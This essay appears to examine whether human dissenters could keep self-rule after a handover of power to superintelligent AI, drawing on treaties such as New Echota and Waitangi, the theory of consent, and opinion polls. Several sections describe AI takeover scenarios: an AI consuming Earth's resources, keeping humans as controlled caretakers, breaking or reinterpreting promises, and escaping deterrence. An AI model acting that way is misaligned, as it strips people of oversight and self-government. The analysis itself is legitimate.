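The Amish, a Christian group who limit their use of modern technology, are probably the most successful dissenters in a rich country. There were about 5,000 of them in 1920, and there are now more than 400,000, mostly in the United States. They own their farms but have no territory or legislature of their own, so they depend on exemptions from other people's laws.

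Those exemptions took a long time to win. In 1965 newspapers printed a photograph of Amish children in Iowa running into a cornfield to escape officials who had come to bus them to a public school. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, and when three fathers from Amish communities stopped sending theirs after the eighth grade, a court fined each of them $5. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled for the fathers. It found that one or two more years of school would do little for children preparing for Amish life, while high school could endanger the community's survival. A committee of outsiders led by a Lutheran minister had organised the fathers' defence, because the Amish are reluctant to defend themselves in court.

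The Amish can keep their own society largely because courts can make a state government follow their rulings, and because exempting a few farmers from high school barely affects other Americans. They also rely on the American army for protection, though they refuse to serve in it.

The people of North Sentinel Island govern themselves much more completely. Perhaps 50 to 200 of them live on an island the size of Manhattan, and India bans outsiders from coming within about five nautical miles of the shore. In 2018 the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had paid fishermen to take him there. The police arrested the fishermen but left the islanders alone.

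The history of the neighbouring islands shows how much this restraint matters. The Great Andamanese numbered several thousand when Britain founded a penal colony among them in 1858. Disease killed most of them, and by 1961 there were 19. The Sentinelese can drive off a missionary with arrows but could not stop the Indian Navy, and they have probably never heard of the government that protects them. They are also safer because India has little use for their island. On Great Nicobar, where a few hundred members of the Shompen tribe live under similar legal protection, India has approved a port, an airport and a new town.

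A written guarantee failed to protect the Sioux's land. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, the United States set aside the western half of what is now South Dakota for their "absolute and undisturbed use" and promised that nobody could take any of it without the signatures of three quarters of their adult men. In 1874 an army expedition found gold in the Black Hills, and miners followed. The government offered to buy the hills, and when the Sioux refused, it stopped keeping the miners out. After war broke out in 1876, Congress cut off the food rations that many Sioux depended on and refused to restore them until the Sioux gave up the hills. About a tenth of the men signed, and Congress took the land anyway.

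In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million for the Black Hills. The Sioux have refused the money, which has grown to more than $1 billion, because they want the land.

Better wording probably could not have saved the Sioux reservation. The treaty already had a supermajority rule, but the government that made the promise also judged whether to keep it, and kept it for only about six years, until the land turned out to be valuable. The Amish were luckier because a court could overrule Wisconsin. Dissenters living beside a superintelligence would be much more like the Sioux, unless somebody else were strong enough to overrule it.

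### Leaving the solar system to humans

Several writers hope that space is large enough that nobody will have to fight over land. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans keep unrestricted control of the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AIs direct the rest of the universe towards whatever is morally best. Most people's moral concerns are about Earth and perhaps its surroundings, so they would get nearly everything they wanted as long as nobody built torture chambers among the distant stars. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that humans might go on making serious moral mistakes nearby, but thinks the compromise is still worthwhile.

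Leaving the solar system to dissenters would deny AI successors only a tiny share of the available resources, since our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars and there are billions of other galaxies. But any successor would start in the solar system. According to *On eating the Sun*, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and the next star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light-years away. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take more than 42 years to get there. That is a short delay for an AI with plans lasting billions of years, but it would matter much more if several AIs were racing one another for the galaxy, because whichever used the Sun first might win.

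This proposal is much more generous than an enclave. If humans really kept the final say over everything they were likely to reach, they would give up very little self-rule, and many people who oppose a handover might accept it. But it covers only the division between humans and AIs, not how humans who want AI rule would share the Earth with those who do not.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, includes an epilogue in which people hold claims on distant galaxies and can sell them. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the rich would buy up the claims, as happened when Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies and many sold them cheaply. The essay proposes making the claims impossible to sell, or handing out only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and leaving the rest for later generations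 to allocate. One reader replied that people could get around this by cloning themselves, since each clone would want a share.

An enclave is also at risk if its members can sell their land. In 1887 Congress began dividing the shared land of American Indian tribes into private plots and selling what it considered surplus. By 1934 the tribes' holdings had fallen from 138 million acres to 48 million. Dissenters might therefore want to ban the sale of enclave land to outsiders, although a ban would make it harder for members to leave with anything.

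*Carving up the future* argues that it is much too soon to divide up the solar system, as European empires would have done, and that people should first agree on a universal promise not to ruin the future. Such a promise would be easier to revise than a division of territory, but it would not give dissenters anywhere to live.

### Yudkowsky's reply

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, disputes the idea that an AI would leave people alone merely because it would lose little by doing so. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy if it left a gap for the light that now reaches Earth. When the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault had $170 billion, the same share of his fortune was $77. He could afford to send you $77, but he won't without a reason.

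Perhaps dissenters could give the AI a reason to let them keep their own society by trading with it. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky answers that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes both countries go on existing. When cars replaced horses, many horses were no longer worth the cost of their feed. Europeans often gained more by taking Native Americans' land than they would have by trading with them. Likewise, an AI could probably make better use of Earth's sunlight than people could, so whatever people sold to the AI would be worth less to it than the sunlight they used.

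Yudkowsky is right that needing few resources to keep people alive doesn't give an AI a reason to do it. But his argument is about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. He calculates that keeping every human body running would take 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts each for eight billion people, which is about one two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He agrees that an AI that wanted to keep humanity alive could do so easily. The small amount of energy needed therefore matters if the AI cares about people even slightly. Paul Christiano, who pioneered methods of training AI on human feedback, has argued that an AI might well care that much, since people spend small amounts on many things they value only a little.

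However, an AI that cared slightly about humans might not give them anything they would choose. A pseudonymous essayist, A. Nobody, thinks AI would probably wipe humanity out, but describes one way a few people might survive. The AI keeps them as emergency caretakers for its machines, in case a solar flare or some other disaster disables its own repair systems. It caps their numbers and controls who has children. They are comfortable and well fed, and after a few generations nobody can imagine living any other way. They have a place of their own, but the AI chose it and decides how they live there.

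### Who would guard the boundary

If dissenters were the weaker side, someone would have to protect them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers this problem for colonies in space. If one settled galaxy conquered another, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, so the threat of punishment would not deter anyone. Forethought therefore proposes putting a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every spacecraft that leaves the solar system. In each colony, the nightwatchman would always be strong enough to defeat everyone else, but it would only stop colonists from seizing other people's property, risking the destruction of the universe, or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Colonists could otherwise govern themselves as they liked.

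The name "nightwatchman" comes from Nozick's term for a state that only protects people from force, theft and fraud. Forethought warns that the nightwatchman might have to monitor every large factory, that the wrong code could last forever, and that one bug could affect every nightwatchman if they were all identical. It says it would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that the machines would enforce only the code.

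A similar guard on Earth could stop the AI-run society from overrunning its neighbours. But the dissenters would then live under an AI that they could not resist, which is what they left to avoid. Perhaps most of them could accept this, as people accept police officers who are stronger than they are, but police officers answer to someone. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could take new rules from legitimate authorities, for example after everyone had voted. If humans could change the rules, much of the arrangement would be delegation rather than a handover. If the guard could ignore the humans, the dissenters would have escaped most of the AI's government but would still have accepted a handover of decisions about war and peace.

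Dissenters might prefer to defend themselves by threatening something the AI needs. *AI 2040* recommends that countries remain able to destroy one another's AI computing hardware, so that none of them dares to break an agreement. An enclave with the same power over the AI's data centres would have a deterrent, at least until the AI had built computers on other planets. But the people under AI rule would have good reason to object, because an attack on the data centres could also shut down their hospitals.

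Failing that, dissenters would have to rely on the AIs' promises. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs might be more trustworthy partners than humans because others could inspect their source code. A commenter objects that today's AIs are trained rather than written line by line, and that they can't interpret their own inner workings any better than a person can read her own neurons. Better methods of interpreting AI systems could change this, but until they do, an AI's promise is weak evidence of how it will act if the dissenters' land turns out to hold something valuable.

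### The shared world

Hirschman noticed that people who leave some institutions still live with their effects. Parents who take their children out of a bad public school still live among the people it has taught. Dissenters would likewise share the oceans and the atmosphere with the AI-run society. If its factories heated the planet, the dissenters' territory would warm too.

By the all-affected principle, dissenters would have a claim to vote on decisions of this kind, while the AI's other subjects would have none. A joint council could deal with pollution and disease, but if the AI had the final say outside the enclave, the council would depend on the AI's cooperation. Dissenters would also lose their share in larger decisions that might never affect them physically, such as whether to fill the galaxy with digital minds. A dissenter who objects only to being ruled by an AI could accept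 this, but one who thinks humanity as a whole should go on choosing its own future would lose most of what she wanted to keep, even if she were left alone.

Self-government would not give the enclave a right to keep slaves or torture prisoners, and the outside world might reasonably use a boundary guard to enforce those limits. But the space plan that accompanies *AI 2040* acknowledges that torture and slavery are hard to define, and that advanced AI might have to help define them. Bentham's Bulldog expects wise AIs to care about animals much more than people do. If such an AI decided that ordinary chicken farming was torture, it could close the enclave's farms and still believe it had kept its promise. The dissenters would need the definitions in writing before they agreed, and someone other than the AI to interpret them.

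### Children born inside

*Yoder* was a decision about parents' rights, and Justice William Douglas dissented in part because two of the three children had not testified. Frieda Yoder, who was 15, had testified that she did not want to go to high school, but Douglas thought the Court should hear from the other two before ruling on their fathers' claims. He wrote that a child who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut might have to break with the Amish tradition.

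About 85% of people who grow up Amish choose to be baptised into the church as young adults, which is some evidence that the life suits them. But a person who leaves at 18 does so with an eighth-grade education and may lose her family's company, so the figure probably overstates how many would join if leaving were easy. Nozick thought children were a difficult problem for his own framework, because they need to know about alternatives that their parents may want to hide from them.

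An enclave could resolve much of this difficulty by teaching every child about life outside, letting them visit, and guaranteeing them a place there when they grow up. The AI-run society would owe its own children the same. Those children might find it harder to leave, because they would have grown up with comforts the enclave could not match, and perhaps without learning to do much for themselves.

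Medicine is a harder problem for the enclave. In rich countries about five children in every thousand die before they turn five. An enclave of 800 million people with ten births a year per thousand people would have eight million births a year and, at that death rate, lose about 40,000 young children annually. If the AI could save nearly all of them, it would be very hard to defend letting them die so that their parents could avoid depending on the AI. Yet an AI with the right to enter the enclave whenever a child would be better off could end up running the enclave, since almost every policy affects children. The enclave could reduce the conflict by accepting medicines across the border and letting its own doctors use them. A few parents would still refuse, and the enclave's own courts could overrule them, as courts now do when parents refuse blood transfusions for their children.

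### A remedy or a lesser wrong

When heirs cannot agree about a farm, courts in many countries will divide the land if they can do so fairly, so that each heir owns a piece outright. This does not wrong an heir who wanted to keep farming, provided his piece is large enough to farm. An enclave could be a similar remedy for people who objected only to being governed by an AI. It could also protect them from replacement, since they could go on having children after everyone else had stopped.

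But the heir's neighbours cannot take his piece back, because a court and a police force enforce the division. If the enclave lasted only as long as the AI chose to tolerate it, the dissenters would have given up their share of final authority in return for permission to live apart. That would still be far better than giving them nothing, but it would not mean they had agreed to the handover.

Dissenters would be in a stronger position if they negotiated the boundary while humans still held power. They could insist on good land and independent guards, and vote against the handover if they did not get them. They could also live in the enclave for ten years before the handover to find out whether its neighbours kept their word. If they had to ask for an enclave afterwards, they would have nothing to bargain with and would have to take whatever land the AI was willing to spare.

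## Past cessions of sovereignty to stronger powers, and whether they were free

Weaker peoples have often negotiated with stronger powers over who would govern them. Many of the resulting agreements were cessions, or formal transfers of sovereignty over a territory or people. Cessions are among the closest precedents for a handover to AI. Whether a people agreed freely depends partly on what it could have done instead.

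### When a lack of alternatives makes agreement unfree

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti holds that a choice is non-voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard of well-being. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, recounts two of Olsaretti's examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody would stop her from leaving, but she stays because she would die on the way, so her choice is non-voluntary. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence she cannot get through. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she is happy there.

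Colburn points out that this makes people's beliefs about their options important. A robber points an empty gun at Hilda, a bank manager, who opens the safe because she thinks the gun is loaded. She could have safely refused, but she still acts non-voluntarily. Similarly, if a company falsely convinced people that the only alternative to a handover was extinction, their agreement would be non-voluntary even though they had other options.

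Colburn also argues that an alternative counts as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the person choosing, or people whose welfare she treats as her own. Otherwise someone who saved a drowning baby because morality left him no choice would be acting non-voluntarily. Olsaretti, replying in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, accepts Colburn's point about beliefs but thinks the moral character of the options should count too. They might therefore disagree about a voter who would do well under human rule but supports a handover because she thinks refusing it would doom strangers.

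Consent can be valid even when a person has no acceptable alternative. Otherwise, the surgeons in Haiti could not have relied on their patients' agreement. The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in a 2012 article (abstract on PhilPeople's *Alan Wertheimer* page) that a value-neutral idea of voluntariness is inadequate here. On his account, coercion also depends on whether the other side's proposal is wrongful.

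Suppose a boatman finds a man drowning and offers to rescue him for $10,000. Compared with drowning, the man gains from the deal. But if the boatman has a duty to rescue him for nothing, the right comparison is with a free rescue, and the boatman is threatening to let him drown unless he pays. The situation used for comparison is called the baseline, and here it determines whether the boatman is making an offer or a threat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought several baselines were useful and that the right one depends on what is at issue.

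Robert Nozick held that a worker who must take a job or starve still chooses voluntarily, provided everyone who limited his options acted within their rights. Olsaretti rejects this rights-based definition in *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998). She gives the example of Daisy, who wants to leave her city but stays because she would not survive the surrounding desert. Olsaretti argues that Daisy does not stay voluntarily, even though nobody has violated her rights.

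Wertheimer's account seems better for deciding whether an agreement gives permission, while Olsaretti's is more useful for deciding who should bear the bad consequences. She thinks people are responsible for the bad consequences of their choices only if they chose voluntarily. A patient's agreement allows a surgeon to amputate her leg, but nobody should then refuse her a wheelchair on the grounds that she chose to lose it. Similarly, a desperate people might validly accept a stronger power's help without giving up the right to complain about what it does later.

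### The Treaty of New Echota

In the early 1830s about 16,000 Cherokee lived in the southeastern United States. Georgia was imposing its laws on them and giving their land to settlers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but President Andrew Jackson's government did not make Georgia stop.

In February 1835 a delegation under the Cherokee's principal chief, John Ross, agreed to let the Senate name a price for the tribe's eastern lands. The Senate suggested up to $5 million. Ross's delegation insisted that the Cherokee people decide in their own council, but the government instead called a meeting at New Echota, Georgia, that December. *Articles of a Treaty*, the official text in the U.S. Statutes at Large, records the government commissioners' notice that they would conclude that anyone who stayed away had agreed to whatever the meeting did.

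Silence can count as consent when a chairman with the right to run the meeting asks his board for objections, but the commissioners had no right to decide how the Cherokee made decisions. A Cherokee who thought the meeting illegitimate could object only by attending it, which would have made it look more legitimate.

About 500 people came to New Echota, according to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *The Treaty of New Echota and the Trail of Tears* (2016). Twenty Cherokee signed the treaty, none of them an officer of the Cherokee government. It ceded 7 million acres for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. The Cherokee National Council rejected it. DocsTeach's *Cherokee Petition in Protest of the New Echota Treaty* reproduces a protest with 3,352 signatures, nearly seven times the number of people who had gone to New Echota. The Senate still approved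 the treaty by a single vote.

Most Cherokee refused to leave. Smithsonian magazine's *The Treaty That Forced the Cherokee People from Their Homelands Goes on View* describes how 7,000 soldiers rounded up families at bayonet point in 1838. About 4,000 people died on the journey west, now known as the Trail of Tears.

The Cherokee who signed the Treaty of New Echota were not simply traitors. They thought their people would lose their land whatever happened, and they wanted the best terms available. The treaty's preamble says that state laws were making their situation worse every day and that they saw no other way of relief. The treaty may have looked better than life under Georgia's laws, but it made the Cherokee give up their land in return for relief from a government that already owed them protection. The doctors in Haiti could not undo the earthquake, but the federal government could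 have tried to restrain Georgia.

The treaty also allowed families to stay in North Carolina, Tennessee or Alabama and claim 160 acres each, if officials judged them likely to become useful citizens. Two months later, the *Supplementary Articles to a Treaty* (U.S. Statutes at Large) cancelled these land claims because Jackson wanted all the Cherokee to move together.

Two of the treaty's promises concerned self-government in the west. One was that no state would ever include the new Cherokee land without the tribe's consent, but in 1907 Congress made it part of Oklahoma. The other was a Cherokee delegate in the House of Representatives "whenever Congress shall make provision for the same", which let the United States decide when to keep its own promise. Blakemore (2022), in *In 1835, the Cherokee were promised a seat in Congress*, reported that tribal leaders were still asking for the seat.

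### The Treaty of Waitangi

Britain sent Captain William Hobson to New Zealand with instructions to get Māori consent before setting up a government. In February 1840 there were about 80,000 Māori and 2,000 settlers, so the chiefs, or rangatira, had a real choice. The main problem was that Britain did not tell them clearly what it was asking for.

The Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti* compares the English and Māori texts of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi. The chiefs cede "sovereignty" in the English text, but in the Māori text they give the British kawanatanga (governance), a word based on "governor". Māori knew the word from the New Testament, where it describes officials like Pontius Pilate, and from the governor of New South Wales. The Māori text also promises that the chiefs will keep their rangatiratanga (chiefly authority), while the English text promises only possession of their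 lands and other property. More than 500 Māori signed by the end of the year, only 39 of them on a sheet with the English text.

Before the first signing, Hobson and his agents read out the Māori text and explained it. The chiefs asked for assurances that the governor would be their equal, not above them. The Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown, examined these conversations in detail. Its *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) concluded that the roughly 115 chiefs who signed that month had agreed to share power, with the governor controlling British subjects and the chiefs still governing their own people. Britain had wanted sovereignty, but it was responsible for making that clear because it had drafted and explained the treaty.

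This is a persuasive way to settle the meaning of an unequal agreement, because otherwise the stronger side could gain by explaining itself badly. It also suggests that the text of a handover should mean what ordinary voters took it to mean, even if the lawyers or AIs that wrote it meant something else.

The finding covers only three signings in the north, and NZ Herald points out that it reversed statements in earlier Tribunal reports. The Tribunal concluded only that the sovereignty the Crown exercises today did not come from an informed cession by these chiefs, and left open how the Crown acquired it.

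Hobson proclaimed British sovereignty over the whole country in May 1840, while his agents were still collecting signatures. By 1858 settlers slightly outnumbered Māori, who could no longer rely on their numbers to hold Britain to its promises. Te Ao Māori News' *Tribunal* (2025) reports the Tribunal's findings about the north in the following century. The Crown set up Māori councils in 1900 but controlled them tightly, gave them little money and eventually took away their powers. Local authorities taxed Māori land, and unpaid taxes contributed to its loss. The Tribunal recommended returning all Crown-owned land in the district, but its recommendations are not binding on the government.

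### The petitions against annexing Hawaii

In 1893 a group of businessmen, mostly American, overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani of Hawaii with help from the American minister and a force of Marines. They declared a republic the next year, and in 1897 it signed a treaty to join the United States. The negotiators on both sides wanted annexation, and neither government asked the Hawaiians.

A newspaper notice from that September, quoted by Images of Old Hawaiʻi, says that the government would not permit a vote. Two Hawaiian organisations therefore collected signatures themselves. The National Archives' *The 1897 Petition Against the Annexation of Hawaii* reports that 21,269 native Hawaiians signed in about three weeks, out of roughly 39,000 people of full or part Hawaiian descent. Of those who signed, 4,938 were minors. The other 16,331 were adults, equal to about 42% of a population that included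 children. The petition is strong evidence that the republic did not speak for the Hawaiians, although it was not a secret ballot and gave people no way to register support for annexation.

Four delegates took the petition to Washington and lobbied senators. By the time they left, only 46 senators supported the treaty, well short of the two thirds it needed, and it failed. Then the Spanish-American War began, and Hawaii looked valuable as a naval base. Supporters of annexation switched to a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house, and Congress passed it in July 1898.

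After the Hawaiians blocked one procedure, their opponents used another. A two-thirds rule for a handover would have the same weakness if officials could get the same result through an ordinary law or a series of contracts with an AI company.

In 1959, about 94% of Hawaii's voters approved statehood. This is good evidence that most of them preferred it to remaining a territory, but the ballot didn't offer independence, and by then native Hawaiians were a minority. In 1993 Congress apologised for the American part in the 1893 overthrow of the Hawaiian kingdom, and acknowledged that native Hawaiians had never given up their claims to sovereignty through their monarchy or a vote. The apology did not restore the kingdom or return any land.

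### The Act of Free Choice in West Papua

The Netherlands kept western New Guinea when the rest of the Dutch East Indies became independent as Indonesia. Indonesia claimed the territory, whose inhabitants call it West Papua, and by late 1961 was threatening to invade. The United States feared that opposing Indonesia would push it towards communism, and pressed the Dutch to negotiate. No Papuans took part in the negotiations. Under the resulting New York Agreement of 1962, Indonesia would run the territory and, by the end of 1969, hold an "act of self-determination" open to all adults.

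Musgrave's *An analysis of the 1969 Act of Free Choice in West Papua* describes how Indonesia banned Papuan political parties and how its army killed many thousands of people while fighting a rebellion. Officials then picked 1,022 delegates from a population of perhaps 800,000, isolated them, and bribed or threatened most if not all of them. According to Inside Indonesia, a minister told the delegates that there was no alternative to staying in Indonesia. They had to deliberate until everyone agreed, and all 1,022 chose Indonesia.

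*Indonesia's 1969 Takeover of West Papua Not by "Free Choice"* (Simpson, 2004) collects declassified American documents from the time. While the delegates were still meeting, the American embassy described the conclusion as "preordained". The ambassador thought that possibly 85 to 90% of the population sympathised with the independence movement. Musgrave reports that the United Nations' own team of experts privately put support for independence at about 95%. But the head of the UN mission did not mention the bribes and threats in his report, and the General Assembly accepted the result by 84 votes to none, with 30 abstentions.

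Outside observers were therefore not enough to protect the Papuans. The observers' job was only to advise and assist, and powerful governments wanted the matter closed. Before President Richard Nixon visited Indonesia that July, his adviser Henry Kissinger told him not to raise the issue.

Indonesia defended its method by saying that the Papuans were too primitive for an ordinary election. The American ambassador had made a similar argument the year before. But if people cannot understand a ballot, that is a reason to postpone a permanent decision, not to let someone else choose who makes it.

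### Newfoundland and Tokelau

Newfoundland, now part of Canada, governed itself until the Great Depression nearly bankrupted it. In 1933 its legislature asked Britain to suspend self-government, and from 1934 a commission appointed by Britain ran the country. Britain promised to restore self-government once Newfoundland could support itself again and its people asked for it. The Second World War then brought full employment and prosperity, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Why did Confederation Win?*

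In 1948 Newfoundland voters chose between keeping the commission, returning to self-government ("responsible government"), and joining Canada ("confederation"). No option won a majority on the first ballot (Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador, *The 1948 Referendums*), and the second ballot dropped the least popular one.

| Option | 3 June 1948 | 22 July 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible government | 69,400 (44.6%) | 71,334 (47.7%) |
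| Confederation with Canada | 64,066 (41.1%) | 78,323 (52.3%) |
| Commission of government | 22,311 (14.3%) | – |

Newfoundlanders probably made the freest choice of any people considered so far. They had an acceptable alternative, since the country was no longer poor enough to need rescuing and self-government was on the ballot. They also heard both sides, because the Catholic archdiocese's newspaper opposed joining Canada, although the campaign in favour was better funded and organised. Active History's *Newfoundland's 1948 Referendum* (2018) says the promise of a welfare state appealed especially to mothers. It also notes that joining Canada restored responsible government, because Newfoundland became a province with its own legislature. Its voters gained seats in the Canadian parliament too.

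The process still had faults. Newfoundland's elected convention had voted 29 to 16 against putting confederation with Canada on the ballot, but Britain, which favoured confederation, put it there anyway. Opponents argued that Britain should first have restored self-government, as it had promised, and let an independent Newfoundland negotiate with Canada. This objection is serious because a party with temporary authority should not use it to arrange what follows, and an AI with emergency powers would have far more influence over the next vote than Britain did.

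Tokelau, three Pacific atolls with about 1,500 people, voted twice on whether to become more independent of a stronger power. New Zealand had governed it since 1926 and was willing to let it become self-governing in free association, which meant Tokelau would run its own affairs and keep close ties to New Zealand. Voters had a draft constitution and a draft treaty to consider, and United Nations observers watched the voting. Approval required two thirds of the valid votes. In February 2006, 349 of 581 (60%) were in favour. In October 2007, 446 of 692 (64%) were in favour, 16 votes too few, so Tokelau remained a territory of New Zealand.

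Tokelau voted on gaining self-government, so it is not a precedent for giving it up. But it shows that a government can set a high threshold and accept the result when the option it prefers narrowly fails. Newfoundland joined Canada permanently with 52% of the vote, while 64% was not enough for Tokelau to gain self-government, so the change that was harder to undo had the lower threshold. Tokelauans can vote again. Several thousand who live in New Zealand could not vote in either referendum, although the result might have affected their families and homeland.

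### The standards that followed

In December 1960 the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 1541, under which a colony could achieve self-government by becoming independent, entering into free association with another country, or integrating into one. Musgrave explains that the resolution sets no conditions for independence because that was the expected outcome. Integration has the strictest conditions because the Assembly considered it irreversible.

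A territory that integrates with another country should already have an advanced stage of self-government and free political institutions, so that its people can make a responsible choice. They should choose with full knowledge of the change in their status, through an informed, democratic and impartial process in which every adult can vote. The union should give them complete equality with the people of the country they join. People in free association, by contrast, keep the freedom to change their status later.

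Another resolution, adopted the day before, said that a lack of political or educational preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence. A people's lack of preparation can therefore count against permanently giving up self-government, but not against gaining it.

Under UN General Assembly Resolution 1541 (1960), a territory's integration into another state should be based on complete equality and on an impartial vote by adults who understand the change. Newfoundland's 1948 vote to join Canada would have met most of these conditions, though its people had not governed themselves for 14 years and Britain was hardly impartial. West Papua's integration into Indonesia in 1969 failed nearly all of them, even though Indonesia had voted for the resolution nine years earlier. A permanent handover to AI could in principle meet the conditions about voting and knowledge, but not the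 one about complete equality, because the AI would have the final say and humans would not.

A second standard is free, prior and informed consent, which developed from indigenous peoples' struggles over land. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, says governments may not relocate indigenous peoples without it. "Free" means without coercion or manipulation. "Prior" means the request comes well before anyone approves or starts a project. A United Nations workshop in 2005 listed what "informed" should cover, including the project's size, duration and reversibility.

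The declaration also says a people should decide through representatives it chose by its own procedures. The meeting at New Echota would have failed that rule. But the declaration does not settle whether a people can always say no. Before passing laws or approving projects that affect indigenous peoples, governments must consult them "in order to obtain" their consent. Many governments read this as a duty to try to get consent, while many indigenous organisations read it as a right to refuse. The second reading is more convincing where a people could lose its home or its self-government, because there is little point in asking for consent if a refusal changes nothing.

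The declaration is not a binding treaty. The only four votes against it came from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which all have long histories of taking indigenous land. All four later endorsed it.

### The same failures in a handover

Four failures recur in these cases, and each could happen again in a handover to AI.

| Failure | Past example | Possible form in a handover |
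|---|---|---|
| Signatories without authority | Twenty Cherokee signed for 16,000 | A company or a few governments agree for everyone |
| Mistranslation | Kawanatanga stood for "sovereignty" | Voters think "human oversight" lets them overrule the AI, but it only lets them comment |
| A threat behind the offer | The United States would not protect the Cherokee from Georgia | Developers who could stop a dangerous race offer a handover as the only way out |
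| No remedy after a breach | Congress never seated the Cherokee delegate | The AI judges complaints about itself |

Whether the third failure occurs depends on the baseline. Compared with an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, almost any orderly handover might look generous. But if the developers have a duty not to endanger people, the right comparison is with a world in which they stop. A developer could reply that its rivals would carry on without it, which would make it less like the boatman, who could rescue the drowning man by himself. That doesn't excuse the developers and governments as a group if they could stop together.

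Some arguments for colonial rule also resemble arguments for a handover. The Waitangi Tribunal's *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti* (2014) quotes a book published in 1837 by the New Zealand Association, a group promoting British settlement. The book said that Māori self-government would fail because Māori did not yet have the necessary "higher degree of intelligence". It predicted that some Māori would accept British rule first and the rest would ask for it once they saw the advantages. The same year, a more sceptical committee of the British Parliament warned against letting settlers' legislatures govern native peoples, because settlers should not judge land disputes to which they were parties.

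The Association was wrong about Māori intelligence, but a superintelligence would be more capable than the people it governed, so the comparison is weak evidence that AI would govern badly. It is better evidence that people who expect to gain from taking power are poor judges of whether others need them to take it. The committee's point about judging one's own disputes would apply however intelligent the ruler was.

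Unlike AI successors, colonisers were human, which made them worse in some ways and better in others. Settlers wanted land for farms and gold mines, a motive an AI might not have. But some people in the colonial powers sided with the colonised. Missionaries lobbied against the New Zealand Association, Americans sent Congress many petitions against Cherokee removal, and later generations apologised and paid some compensation. An AI government might have no such opposition, especially if it consisted of many copies of one model.

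Each of these agreements also left other countries outside it. Indonesia invaded and annexed East Timor in 1975, and for years the annexation looked permanent. Foreign governments and the United Nations kept the question open, and in 1999 Indonesia allowed a vote in which 78.5% chose independence. After a worldwide handover, there would be no outside power to put pressure on the AI.

The strongest reason to expect AI to do better is that engineers might be able to design it to keep its promises. Governments often break treaties because the people in charge change. One American president signed a treaty to annex Hawaii in 1893, the next withdrew it, and the one after that signed another. An AI could in principle hold to the same commitments for centuries, and would not need to win settlers' votes.

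This would be an improvement, but people would need good evidence of it before they gave up the power to enforce the promises themselves. The two sides could also still disagree about what had been promised. Britain could claim to have kept the English text of the treaty while breaking the Māori one, and an AI could likewise keep to its own reading of an agreement that people had understood differently.

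Keeping promises would not fix the other failures either, because they happen before the AI has made any promise. An honest AI might refuse to accept authority from people who had no right to give it. President Grover Cleveland did something similar when he withdrew the first treaty to annex Hawaii and sent an investigator, who found that the overthrow had been illegal. But the businessmen in Honolulu refused to give up power, and five years later the United States annexed the islands under a different president. One AI's refusal would likewise protect people only if nobody could replace it with another AI that would accept.

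## What people now say they want, and who is deciding

Nobody has held a vote on a handover to AI, so the best evidence of what people want comes from opinion polls. Most Americans dislike the idea. There is less evidence from other countries, and it is more mixed.

### What Americans say

The most relevant survey comes from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democrats. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that the firm asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies would regard as a success.

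| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

With 2,000 people, random sampling error is only about two percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain these majorities. Wording probably matters more, since the results differ by eight points between "an AI-run future" and "a world run by superintelligent AI", which sound much the same.

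Some people who did not reject AI rule did not favour it either. Asked about a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. If a similar share were unsure about living under a superintelligence, about a quarter of Americans would be willing to do so. A vote on a handover held today would almost certainly fail in the United States, even if it needed only a simple majority.

Teslo reads the results as a rejection of AI even if it goes well, rather than a fear that it will go wrong. That is convincing about work, since someone can value her job however generous the alternative is. It is less convincing about AI rule, because a respondent who hears about a benevolent superintelligence may not believe that it would stay benevolent. Better evidence could change her mind, but no evidence about the AI would satisfy someone who objects to losing self-rule. Pollsters could separate these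 groups by asking people whether they would still object if the AI were certain to keep its promises.

The result on legal rights counts against the proposal to hand over power by giving digital minds the vote. But it does not show that such minds would have no claim to rights. In 1959, 67% of the Swiss men who voted in a referendum opposed letting women vote in national elections, and that did not show that women had no claim to the vote.

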